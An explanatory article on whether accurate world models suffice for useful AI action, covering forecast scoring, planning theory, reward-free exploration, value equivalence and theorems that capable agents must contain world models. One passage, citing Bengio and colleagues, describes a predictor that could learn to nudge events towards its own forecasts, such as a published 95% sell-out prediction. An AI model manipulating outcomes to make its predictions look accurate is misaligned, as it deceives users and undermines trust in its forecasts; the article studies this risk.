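# Accurate World Models and Useful Action as Goals for AI Development

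## Prediction, action and what connects them

Developers can train an artificial intelligence (AI) system to predict the world accurately, to act usefully in it, or to do both. A weather-forecasting neural network learns to match recorded weather, while a chess program trained by playing to win learns which moves to make. Most chatbots are trained in both ways. In *pretraining* the model learns to predict text, and in *post-training* its developers shape its behaviour with examples, ratings and rewards for completed tasks. Researchers disagree about how far prediction alone could go. Some think that an accurate model of the world is the main thing to build, and that goals and actions can come later or from outside. Others think that a system trained only to predict lacks something that no improvement in accuracy can supply.

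### World models

A *world model* is a learned model that predicts how the world will change, often given an action. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, describes the core of a world model as predicting transitions. The model estimates p(s′ | s, a), the probability that an environment in state s moves to state s′ after action a. Another survey, *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), defines a world model by its function and does not specify an architecture, so the state can be represented as pixels, lists of objects, physical variables or the compressed internal codes of a neural network.

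The surveys differ on how useful a model must be to count as a world model. *World Models* (2026) requires a world model to respond to particular actions, predict many steps ahead, and feed its predictions into some later decision. Read strictly, the last condition would exclude a weather model whose forecasts nobody acts on. Chu and colleagues count a weather emulator as a world model even if it has no decision-making part. Their wider definition suits the question of whether prediction is enough for useful action, since the narrower one settles part of the answer by definition. A prediction can also look realistic without being useful. A video generator can produce a convincing clip of a car on a wet road and still be wrong about where the car would go if the driver braked a second earlier.

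Before AI was a field, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head, which would let it react to situations before they arise. He defined a model as a physical system that works in the same way as the process it imitates, in the respects that matter at the time. His example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like a tide but combines oscillations so that its output follows the water level. An engineer who designs a bridge in thought does something similar, and so doesn't have to build a series of bridges and test each by sending a train over it.

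Craik's organism, however, needs a standard of what is best as well as a model, since it is supposed to try out alternatives and "conclude which is the best of them". The harbour master supplies that standard when using the tide predictor, which has none of its own.

AI researchers took up the idea early. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it through SHRDLU, a late-1960s program that answered questions about blocks on a tabletop, to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who rejected it in the 1980s, arguing that "the world is its own best model". Handwritten models failed in realistic settings, but neural networks revived the approach because they can learn a model from data. The computer scientist Stuart Russell disputed that world models are new, saying in Brodsky's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that AI had used them since the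 1950s.

### Scoring a prediction

A *predictive objective* is a training target that rewards only the match between predictions and observed data. The Brier score, a common measure for probability forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of frost scores 0.49 if frost comes and 0.09 if it does not. If frost comes on 30% of such nights, the average score is 0.21. Forecasting either 50% or 10% on those nights would raise the average to 0.25. The forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability, regardless of how frost affects crops or the people who grow them.

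A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given probability p happen a fraction p of the time. For example, frost comes on 30% of the nights with a 30% forecast. Calibration is only part of accuracy. If frost comes on 30% of all spring nights, a forecaster who announces 30% every evening is perfectly calibrated but never distinguishes nights with frost from nights without it. A good forecaster also needs *resolution*, the meteorologists' term for giving different probabilities to nights that turn out differently.

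### From a prediction to an action

Acting also requires a *reward function*, which scores outcomes by how much they are wanted, and a *planner*, which uses a world model and the reward function to choose actions. In the simplest case, the planner computes the sum of p(s′ | s, a) × R(s′, a) over possible next states s′ for each available action a, where R is the reward. It then selects the action with the highest total.

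A *policy* is a rule that maps a situation, and sometimes a goal, to an action. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto gives the standard formal definition, a function that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, adjusting its policy to collect more reward over time. A policy can come from a planner, but a network can also learn by practice to go straight from situation to action without an explicit forecast. An *agent* is a system that selects actions for their effects on the world, with or without such a forecast.

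Chu and colleagues call the world model "descriptive" and the planner "normative". Because the two are separate, engineers can ask whether a failed system predicted wrongly or pursued the wrong goal, and they can attach many planners to one model.

Two people with the same forecast can be right to act differently. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of frost tonight, and two farmers would each lose 100 if frost hit their uncovered crops. Leaving a crop uncovered then has an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30. Covering it prevents the damage, but costs one farmer 10 and the other, whose field is harder to reach, 40. Only the first farmer should cover the crop.

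Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, an article from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, give the general rule that one should take precautions when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. The two farmers' thresholds are 10% and 40%. Each farmer does the same thing for any forecast between those values, so refining a forecast from 30% to 35% changes neither farmer's decision. A far better forecast of the wind over a distant bay doesn't change their decisions either, if neither of them cares about the wind there.

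The value of better frost forecasts depends on the farmer. With perfect foresight, the two farmers would cover only on the three nights in ten when frost comes. The farmer with cheap covers would then spend an average of 3 a night, instead of the 10 spent with the 30% forecast. The other farmer's average cost would fall from 30 to 12. The same gain in accuracy is therefore worth 7 a night to the first farmer and 18 to the second. It is worth nothing to a farmer whose covers cost 120, because that farmer never covers.

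Estimates for real orchards vary just as widely. In *The Value of Frost Forecasting*, Baquet, Halter and Conklin (1976) simulated orchard operators' decisions and valued official US frost forecasts at $5.39 per acre per day and perfect forecasts at $8.57. The figure was $191.39 for operators assumed to start in complete ignorance, so the operators' prior knowledge affected the value far more than perfecting the forecasts did.

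Accuracy is still a reasonable target for a forecasting service. Palmer and Richardson cite the meteorologist Allan Murphy's 1966 proof that if users' cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average economic value of a forecast equals its Brier skill score, a standard measure of accuracy. So for a service with a large and varied public, improving accuracy is close to improving usefulness. The equality holds for the average across users, and it assumes that every user knows their own costs and follows the threshold rule.

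### Beliefs and desires

Philosophers described the same division long before engineers did. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that reason alone can never move anyone to act, and wrote that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". People can use reason to discover which causes lead to which effects, but the discovery won't move them to act if they are indifferent to both. A merchant adds up an account in order to pay a debt, but the arithmetic doesn't make him want to pay it.

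Elizabeth Anscombe gave the modern version of this distinction in 1957, using an example that *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) discusses. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical, but if the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in what he bought, whereas if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. A belief has to fit the world, like the detective's list, while a desire is something for the world to fit, like the shopper's. In an AI system, the world model corresponds to the detective's list and the reward function to the shopper's.

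The distinction is harder to define than the anecdote suggests. The philosopher Michael Smith proposed that a belief tends to disappear when a person perceives the contrary, while a desire tends to persist and move the person to change things. Sobel and Copp offer counterexamples to both halves of this proposal. Fred sees black storm clouds and agrees that it looks like rain, but stays sure that it will not rain. Sue wants her football team to win until it starts losing, then stops wanting it to. Sobel and Copp conclude that attempts to make the metaphor exact either misclassify such cases or assume the difference they are meant to explain.

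This matters little for a system with separate parts, because the designers decide which part the data will correct and which part will direct the actions. It matters more for a single large network, whose internal states don't come labelled as beliefs or desires. Researchers have to work out from the network's behaviour and internals whether anything in it functions as a goal.

### Accuracy as a score and accuracy as a goal

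An agent can close a gap between its prediction and the world by revising the prediction or by changing the world to match it. *Direction of Fit*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, illustrates both with a robot that shakes hands. The robot starts with an expectation of how the handshake will go, and one parameter sets how far it revises that expectation on contact. With a high setting, it revises completely and the handshake is limp. With a low setting, it keeps its expectation and forces the other person's hand into the expected motion.

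The phrase "trained for accuracy" can be ambiguous in the same way. Accuracy may be a score used in training, where an algorithm compares the model's outputs with recorded data and adjusts the model to reduce the error. It may also be a goal that a system pursues by acting, in which case changing the world is one way to reach it. Suppose the frost forecaster's computer also predicts whether the local shop will sell out of crop covers. Publishing a 95% chance could send every farmer to the shop and make the prediction come true. A training process that uses only last year's sales doesn't reward this, because those sales are already fixed. A system that pursued accuracy as a goal would have a reason to publish the 95% no matter how much stock the shop had.

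*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system that honestly predicts the effects of actions, including the effects of its own published answers, from an agent that makes predictions in order to influence outcomes. The paper warns that developers could create such an agent by accident, for example by choosing between versions of a model according to how accurate each proved after release. A version that nudged events towards its own forecasts would then appear more accurate than an honest one. It is still disputed whether training on a fixed record is enough to keep a model from developing the goal of influencing outcomes.

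The gap between score and goal exists for usefulness too. Developers can score a system on how well it satisfies users and reward it accordingly, but this does not determine what the finished system will pursue in situations its training never covered.

### Three meanings of "sufficient"

Whether an accurate world model is sufficient depends on the goal, and people arguing about AI often conflate performing tasks, helping people and being safe.

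A system can perform a task if it can bring about the stated result, using whatever planner and reward function it needs. One example is a machine that reads the weather forecast and covers a field on the right nights.

Helping people takes more than accurate forecasts and reliable action. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished a forecast's quality (its match with observations) from its value (the benefit decision makers get by using it). A covering machine set up with the first farmer's costs would faultlessly cover the second farmer's field at every 30% forecast, but leave that farmer worse off by an average of 10 on each such night. A forecast that arrives after dark, or that the farmer does not believe, has no value, however good its quality.

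An AI system may cause harm because it has acquired goals of its own, because it makes mistakes, or because a person uses its correct predictions to hurt others. An accurate model of how a disease spreads would help a health ministry but might also help someone planning an attack. Bengio and colleagues limit their safety argument to harm from goals hidden in the predictor itself, so it doesn't cover mistakes or misuse. A system can also be safe without being useful, as a weather model may be if nobody consults it.

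The main proposals for what to build differ in where they put the system's goals. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, wants machines to learn world models largely from sensory data such as video and then plan with them. Yoshua Bengio, another deep learning pioneer, wants to train a predictor for accuracy alone and keep any agency in separate code that people can audit. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, holds that intelligence requires goals and that a system must learn from the consequences of its own actions. The companies behind the leading language models start with text prediction and then train the model to be useful.

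## What theory says an accurate model can guarantee

The best support for building an accurate model first and adding goals later comes from the mathematics of sequential decisions. Researchers usually describe such a problem as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), a reward r(s, a) for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so distant rewards matter less. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onwards.

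A planner with a perfect model can find the best policy without acting in the world. One method, value iteration, starts with a guess v(s) for the value of every state. It then replaces each guess with the largest value of r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) over all actions a, and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ, so the guesses converge on the true optimal values. The best action in each state is then the one that maximizes the same expression. The transition probabilities don't depend on the reward, so an exact planner can use the same model to find an optimal policy for any goal that someone can write as a reward function.

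### How much a small error can cost

Learned models are never perfect. The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits the damage that a slightly wrong model can do. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it in this form for rewards between 0 and 1:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

Here V is the true value of a policy and V̂ is its value according to the model. ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward, and ε_T is the largest error in the next-state probabilities, measured as the sum of the absolute differences over all next states. If the model's only error is to shift 0.01 of probability from one next state to another, ε_T is 0.02, because one probability is 0.01 too low and the other is 0.01 too high.

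With a discount factor of 0.99, 1/(1 − γ) is 100, which is also the highest value any state can have, and the squared factor is 10,000. If the rewards are exact and the model misplaces 1% of the probability, the bound is 99 out of a possible 100, so it rules out almost nothing. For a bound of 1, the model can misplace only about one part in ten thousand. The factor is squared because errors can enter at each of the roughly 100 steps that matter, and each error can lead to a state from which the next 100 or so steps are also wrong.

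Lobel and Parr showed that the original lemma overstates the possible error. Its proof adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, so the total can eventually exceed 100%. They instead tracked how much the true and modelled distributions still overlap after each step, and got the bound 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)), which is about 50 in the same example.

No better bound is possible, because an error this large can occur. Suppose a machine earns 1 at every step forever, but the model includes a 1% chance at each step that it breaks down permanently. The machine's true value is 100, and its value under the model is about 50.

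A planner can make the right decision even when its value estimates are wrong. Lobel and Parr show that a planner using the wrong model loses at most twice the bound on its value error. In the worst case, the model undervalues the best policy and overvalues the chosen one, each by the full bound, but the loss is often far smaller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example of an owner deciding when to replace an ageing engine. The average value error was 0.50 with 25 observations of each combination of state and action, and 0.036 with 5,000. Yet the planner found the correct policy in all 200 runs at every sample size. The two farmers' frost decisions were similarly stable.

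*On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a version of the lemma for smooth worlds without randomness, where the real and predicted paths can drift apart. The proof requires the growth factor of the gap between them per step, multiplied by the discount factor γ, to be below 1. If γ is 0.99, the gap can grow by at most about 1% per step. The theorem gives no guarantee for a system such as a double pendulum, where tiny differences soon become large.

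### Average accuracy and the planner

The simulation lemma assumes a small error in every state, but training normally reduces the average error over recorded data. This difference matters more when a planner uses the model, because the planner picks the policy with the highest predicted score, and errors in the model can inflate that score. Suppose a digital map is right about 999 roads in 1,000 but shows a bridge that doesn't exist. A driver wandering at random would rarely notice, but a route planner would send much of the cross-river traffic to the missing bridge.

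*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) bounds the error in a policy's value using the model's average error on its training data. The bound depends on a constant κ, chosen so that no policy of interest visits any combination of state and action more than κ times as often as the training data does. The error in the policy's value is then at most κ times the average error on the data, multiplied by some further constants. If κ is 50, the model's average error may be 50 times larger in the situations the planner reaches than on the training data. If a policy reaches a situation that the data never includes, no finite κ exists and the guarantee does not apply.

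Dann and colleagues propose training the model against the policy that most exposes its errors. They prove that an agent could help find such policies if its reward were the size of the model's error. The agent would seek the places where the model's error is largest, and developers could collect more data there.

### Learning a world before knowing the goal

If developers want a model that will serve any later goal, they need data that covers every place a planner might go. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how a learner can collect it. The learner first explores an unknown environment without seeing any reward. Then someone reveals a reward function, and the learner must produce a good policy without collecting any more data. The method has four steps:

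1. For each state and each time step, the learner invents a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that time and 0 otherwise. It uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find policies that get there as often as possible.
2. It repeatedly picks one of these policies at random, runs it and records what happens.
3. It estimates each transition probability by counting. If action a in state s led to state s′ in 30 of 100 recorded cases, the estimate is 0.3.
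4. When the real reward function arrives, a planner combines it with the estimated probabilities and computes a policy.

Some states are almost impossible to reach, so the learner can't gather enough data about them. Jin and colleagues show that it can ignore these states. If no policy reaches a state more than once in a million attempts, even a bad error there hardly changes the value of any policy. With enough exploration, the learner can find close to optimal policies for any number of reward functions, even ones designed by an adversary.

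Preparing for every possible goal takes more data than preparing for one. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, and ε the largest acceptable shortfall from the best policy's performance. Jin and colleagues prove that any reward-free method needs at least on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes. If the learner knows the reward in advance, on the order of SAH²/ε² episodes is enough. The first number is S times the second, so in a world with 1,000 states, preparing for every goal takes about 1,000 times as much data.

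The extra factor arises because the learner must estimate more about each action when the reward isn't known in advance. With a known reward, it needs to estimate little more than one number, the action's expected value. If the reward is specified later, it may assign any value to any destination, so the learner must estimate the probability of each destination separately. The proof uses a starting state from which every action leads to many possible end states with nearly equal probabilities. By varying the values of the end states, one could work out the small differences between these probabilities from the policies the learner returns, so the learner must have collected enough data to detect them. Placing many such starting states at the bottom of a branching tree multiplies the amount of data needed again.

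Collecting fresh data for every goal would also take many samples. With 1,000 states, that approach needs about as many samples as reward-free exploration when there are roughly 1,000 goals, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Later work showed that developers who can accept less than complete generality need far less exploration. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) limits the number of reward functions to at most a polynomial in S, A and H. The learner doesn't see these rewards while exploring, and they can't depend on the data it collects. When transition probabilities can change from step to step, the method needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes for small enough ε. Even a learner that knows its single reward in advance can't improve on that rate.

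*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) extends this result to larger values of ε. It also proves that arbitrary rewards in this setting require data on the order of S²AH³/ε², so the factor of S remains if the goals are unrestricted. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that with N goals the required data grows at least with the logarithm of N, because the learner must also estimate N reward functions. By that measure, a million goals require only twice as much data as a thousand. An all-purpose model therefore requires a lot of data mainly when it has to work for goals that someone picks after looking for its weak points.

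These theorems apply to a world described as a finite table, in which learning about one state reveals nothing about another. A panel of 30 on-off switches has more than a billion states, so a factor of S would be far too large to be practical. Practical systems depend on similarities between states, and Jin and colleagues left that case to future work.

### Models that are adequate for a purpose

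A model can also be perfect for a task while predicting badly. Dann and colleagues imagine a room with a television showing static. The static is irrelevant to the agent's task, but it is hard to predict and makes up much of what the agent observes. A model that ignores the static gives the exact value of every policy but would do poorly on a test of predicting the whole scene.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a definition based on the *Bellman update*, a step that planners use to calculate values. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the update gives each state s a new number, the expected value of r(s, a) + γv(s′) when π chooses the action. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same updates for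 every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets identical answers from both models, however much their other predictions differ.

Grimm and colleagues then calculated a limit on how many quantities in the model can still vary independently, which is the dimension of the set of adequate transition models. With known rewards, m independent policies and k independent functions, this dimension is at most |S|(|S||A| − mk), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

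With 10 states and 2 actions, a model has 20 rows of 10 probabilities. Each row must add up to 1, so 180 numbers are free without further restrictions. If the two policies are "always take the first action" and "always take the second", then m = 2. With 5 independent functions, the bound is 10 × (20 − 10) = 100, which may leave a large family of adequate models. Each additional function lowers the bound by 20, so with 10 functions it reaches 0 and only the true model is left.

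A developer who needs only a few value functions can choose the simplest adequate model, which uses less memory and computation. As the number of value functions grows, fewer inaccurate models remain adequate, until only a completely accurate model will do. Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence explains the success of several earlier systems, including the game-playing program MuZero.

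### How the best fit can miss the best choice

The usual way to train a transition model is *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the model that gives the recorded data the highest probability. If the available models include the true one, this method finds it given enough data, and the true model is adequate for every purpose. Grimm and colleagues prove in their Proposition 3 that when the models have too little capacity to represent the truth, maximum likelihood can fail to choose an adequate model even if one is available.

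In a simplified version of their example, a gardener can give seedlings treatment A or treatment B. Each plant ends up thriving, stunted or dead, and only thriving plants sell. The gardener's model has one adjustable number for each treatment, the probability of stunting. The model always splits the remaining probability equally between thriving and dying.

| Treatment and model | Thriving | Stunted | Dead |
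|---|---|---|---|
| A, true probabilities | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| A, maximum likelihood | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| A, value equivalent for sales | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| B, true probabilities and both models | 30% | 40% | 30% |

Treatment A is better for sales, because 40% of plants thrive under it, compared with 30% under B. The maximum-likelihood model matches A's 60% stunting rate, which forces its estimate of thriving to 20%, so a gardener who relies on it chooses B. The value-equivalent model leads to the right choice, although it fits the data for treatment A much worse. Its average logarithmic score, which maximum likelihood minimises, is 1.33, compared with 0.95 for the maximum-likelihood model.

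The result reverses if the gardener only wants the plants to survive. All plants survive under A and 70% under B, so A is again the right choice. Maximum likelihood predicts 80% survival for A, which leads to the right decision, while the model tailored to sales predicts 60%, which leads to the wrong one. Fitting the data is therefore a reasonable compromise when the purpose is unknown, since tailoring a model to one purpose can make it worse for others.

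*Objective mismatch* is the gap between the error that training reduces and the performance the model should support. Researchers have measured it in trained agents.

### Every measure of accuracy favours some decisions

An accuracy score gives some decisions more weight than others. Researchers call a score *proper* if, like the Brier score, it rewards forecasters for reporting the true probability. The Brier score is also closely connected to the farmers' decisions.

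A user can pay c for protection against an event that would otherwise cost 1, and does so if the forecast probability p is above c. If the event doesn't happen, a user who bought protection has wasted c. If it happens, a user without protection has lost 1 − c more than necessary. These losses can be added up over many users whose values of c are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the event happens, the users with c above p are unprotected, and their avoidable losses total ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²/2. If it doesn't happen, the users with c below p have bought protection they didn't need, and their losses total ∫₀ᵖ c dc = p²/2. Both totals are half the Brier score. Murphy's 1966 result about evenly spread users reflects the same relationship.

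Other proper scores spread the weight differently. The logarithmic score for a yes-or-no event is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. The same calculation produces this score if each user has the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), so a user who acts at a 1% risk counts about 25 times as much as one who acts at 50%. Any proper score for a yes-or-no event that meets mild technical conditions is a weighted total over such decisions.

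The weights can determine which of two forecasters is more accurate. Suppose frost has a 40% chance on cold nights and a 1% chance on mild ones, and both kinds of night are equally common. Ann forecasts 50% on cold nights and Ben forecasts 0.01% on mild ones, but both are otherwise exactly right. The Brier score penalizes Ann's mistake about 100 times as much as Ben's, while the logarithmic score penalizes Ben's nearly twice as much as Ann's. A farmer who covers crops above a 45% risk should listen to Ben, while an orchid grower who acts on a 0.5% risk should listen to Ann.

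Every strictly proper score gives the best expected result to the true probabilities, so the choice of score would not matter if a model could learn them exactly. For any model that does not, choosing a score partly means choosing whose decisions to protect from the model's errors.

### The errors that a decision can tolerate

Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal*, ask how a model can be wrong and still lead to optimal decisions. At minimum, the model must rank the right action first in every state. They derive a necessary and sufficient condition for this, and a simpler condition that is sufficient. Let V* be the value of a state when the agent acts optimally from then on. The simpler condition is that the model's error in the expected V* of the next state is the same for every state and action. A constant error cancels out when the planner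 compares actions.

Neither condition requires the model to fit the data well, so a model that predicts a single outcome can be optimal even in a random world. But the right single prediction isn't always the average outcome, as Anand and colleagues show with a simulated home battery. The owner pays twice as much to buy electricity as they get for selling it, and the household's unpredictable consumption shifts the charge by up to 5% of capacity at each step. The best-fitting single prediction is the average next charge, which leaves out the random shift. Under that model, it is safe to sell electricity until the battery is exactly empty. In the simulated world, about half of such sales would take the charge below the lower limit and incur a heavy penalty. The average-outcome model produced a policy very different from the optimal one.

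Anand and colleagues show that average predictions are optimal when the dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic. They can also be close to optimal when the task is to keep a smooth system near a target, as in much of robotics and industrial control. Relying on them is riskier when the objective is money or energy and the best plan reaches a hard limit or a sudden change in price.

Adjusting a model that already fits well can still improve its performance. In a simulation of a Norwegian house with heat pumps, Anand and colleagues used reinforcement learning to adjust a well-fitted linear model, scoring it on electricity costs and comfort. Performance improved by about 9%.

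The theory is hard to apply directly because its conditions contain V*, which developers know only after solving the decision problem. Anand and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a model that fits the data and adjusting it based on the decisions it produces. The adjusted model depends on the reward function, so a new goal may require retraining.

### What the proofs assume

The assumption that planning is exact is the easiest to overlook. A chess program has a perfect model of the board and a clear goal, but no computer can follow every line of play to its end. Jin and colleagues allow for an imperfect planner by adding its error to the errors from the model, and a better model doesn't reduce the loss from planning error.

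Good data coverage is also hard to get outside a simulator. Reward-free exploration needs a learner that can try every action many times in every state it can readily reach, including actions that turn out to be disastrous. A hospital can't let a learner experiment on patients this way. A model trained on existing records learns only from the situations people recorded, and a planner may choose actions that hardly anyone has tried. Dann and colleagues point out that developers can't cover the policies that exploit a model's errors until they find those policies.

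Every theorem here also takes the reward function as given. In reward-free exploration, someone gives it to the planner, and value equivalence and the work of Anand and colleagues both measure success by it. A reward function is easy to write for covering a field on frosty nights and much harder to write for helping a person. The simulation lemma treats a mistaken reward as an error of size ε_R but doesn't limit how far the reward may be from what people want. Lobel and Parr note that at ε_R = 1 the two reward functions can be completely different. The error in value can then be as large as the highest possible value, even if every transition probability in the model is exact.

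## Proofs that capable agents must have a world model

Developers who train a system only to act well may get an accurate world model as a by-product. Researchers have been trying since 1970 to prove when this has to happen.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that responds to events in a system, as a control tower responds to aircraft. The event and the response together determine an outcome. They counted regulation as successful if the outcomes had the lowest possible *entropy*, which roughly means they varied as little as possible. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same event.

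If one of the best regulators sometimes gives different responses to the same event, those responses must all lead to the same outcome. Otherwise, a designer could lower the entropy by shifting some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one, and the regulator would not be one of the best. The designer can therefore keep one response to each event and drop the others. Conant and Ashby called the resulting table of events and responses a model of the system, and concluded that a successful and efficient brain must build models of its environment. They conceded that a needlessly complex regulator could be just as successful without being a model.

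The standard complaint is that the table may contain almost no information about the system. Suppose a shopkeeper keeps a window display dry by leaving an awning open all year. The table lists "open" for sun, rain and snow. It meets Conant and Ashby's definition of a model, but nobody could use it to predict the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues therefore argue in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that a fixed table of responses is not meaningful evidence of a model. Defining success as minimal entropy is also weak, because a broken heater that holds a room at exactly 50°C would succeed.

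Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a broader version by changing what "model" means. They showed that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment that change consistently with what it senses. These beliefs may be trivial, as when an observer says the awning believes only that the weather might be anything. Another observer could attribute different beliefs to the same machine, so the model is also partly the observer's choice.

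Trivial models are compatible with Brooks's view that the world is its own best model. In his 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation*, he argued that intelligent behaviour can come from a constant loop of sensing and acting, with no stored representation of the world. Simple machines support his argument. For example, a toy vehicle with two light sensors, each wired to the wheel on the opposite side, will steer towards a lamp without predicting anything. But that is only one task, and an agent that can pursue many different goals may need a world model.

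### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues set out to prove that capable agents must have a world model. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, where every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the full state, and its policy is deterministic, so it always takes the same action given the same history and goal.

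A goal in this setting requires the agent to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined in a sequence, whose *depth* n is the number of sub-goals it contains. They can also be combined as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for each goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

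Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 for goals of depth 11 and 0.07 for goals of depth 101. Even a poor agent must encode an accurate model if it can handle very deep goals. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate has the same bound of 0.07 if it does so for every goal up to depth 901.

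The proof relies on offering the agent bets. Suppose an engineer wants to use a robot's policy to find out how often a sticky door opens when pushed. The engineer gives the robot the goal of pushing the door ten times and having it open either at most r times or more than r times. The robot must commit to one alternative with its first move, for example by stepping left or right. The engineer records only that move and repeats this for each r from 0 to 10.

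If the door opens on 70% of pushes, "more than 6" has a 65% chance and "at most 6" has 35%, so an optimal robot chooses "more than 6". At r = 7, it switches to "at most 7", which has a 62% chance. Because the switch happens at the median number of openings, the engineer can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten. Any door that opens on between 65% and 74% of pushes would produce the same choices. With 100 pushes, the range would be about one percentage point wide. A robot that sometimes fails may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

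Each push takes two sub-goals, one to reach and push the door and one to get a particular result, and the first move takes another, so a bet on k pushes has depth 2k + 1. Depths 11 and 101 correspond to 5 and 50 pushes. Substituting 2k + 1 for n turns the error bound into √(P(1 − P) / (k(1 − δ))). When δ is 0, this is the standard error of a frequency measured by watching k real pushes.

Rare events can still be missing from the model. If P is 0.001, the error bound at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, nearly five times the true probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. This is a serious gap if the event is a disaster.

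Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if it pursues only immediate outcomes. Suppose a robot can push one of two doors once. To choose well, it only has to know which door opens more often. It would make the same choice whether the doors open 90% and 60% of the time or 9% and 6%, so its choice reveals neither probability. Their second theorem generalizes this, showing that nobody can use the policy of an optimal agent with only next-step goals to narrow down the transition probabilities at all.

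The extraction method was tested on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from recordings of random behaviour, and those with longer recordings could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals at every depth, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. Even so, the average error of the extracted models was low, and it shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as n, the goal depth the agents could handle, increased. This suggests that the method may recover an accurate model from agents that only perform well on average. However, the test was small, and even this world has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, each of which needs on the order of n queries.

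### Which agents the proofs cover

The goals in the proof are unusually informative, because an agent that bets well on how often a door opens has come close to reporting the probability. Ordinary tasks may require much less knowledge of the environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that, for an agent with a single goal in a world with n states and m actions, the optimal policy contains n log m bits of information about the environment. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full table of transition probabilities has 1,900 independent numbers. An agent with a narrow purpose may need only a value-equivalent model, or even less.

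*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires a low failure rate only on average over a set of bets, rather than competence at every goal, and it allows the agent to randomize its actions. The resulting guarantee is weaker. In Richens and colleagues' theorem, the error approaches zero as goals get deeper, for any δ below 1. In Nayebi's, an average failure rate of 10% allows an average error of more than 0.1 at any depth, so the agent could know most of the world well and be ignorant of the rest. Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

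An agent that isn't optimal may be unable to stay competent at every depth. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if such an agent is deterministic and chooses each action from the current state and goal alone, no upper limit below 1 on its failure rate holds at all depths. Richens and colleagues' theorem still applies at a fixed depth, but we can't assume that a real agent's failure rate will stay the same as its goals get deeper.

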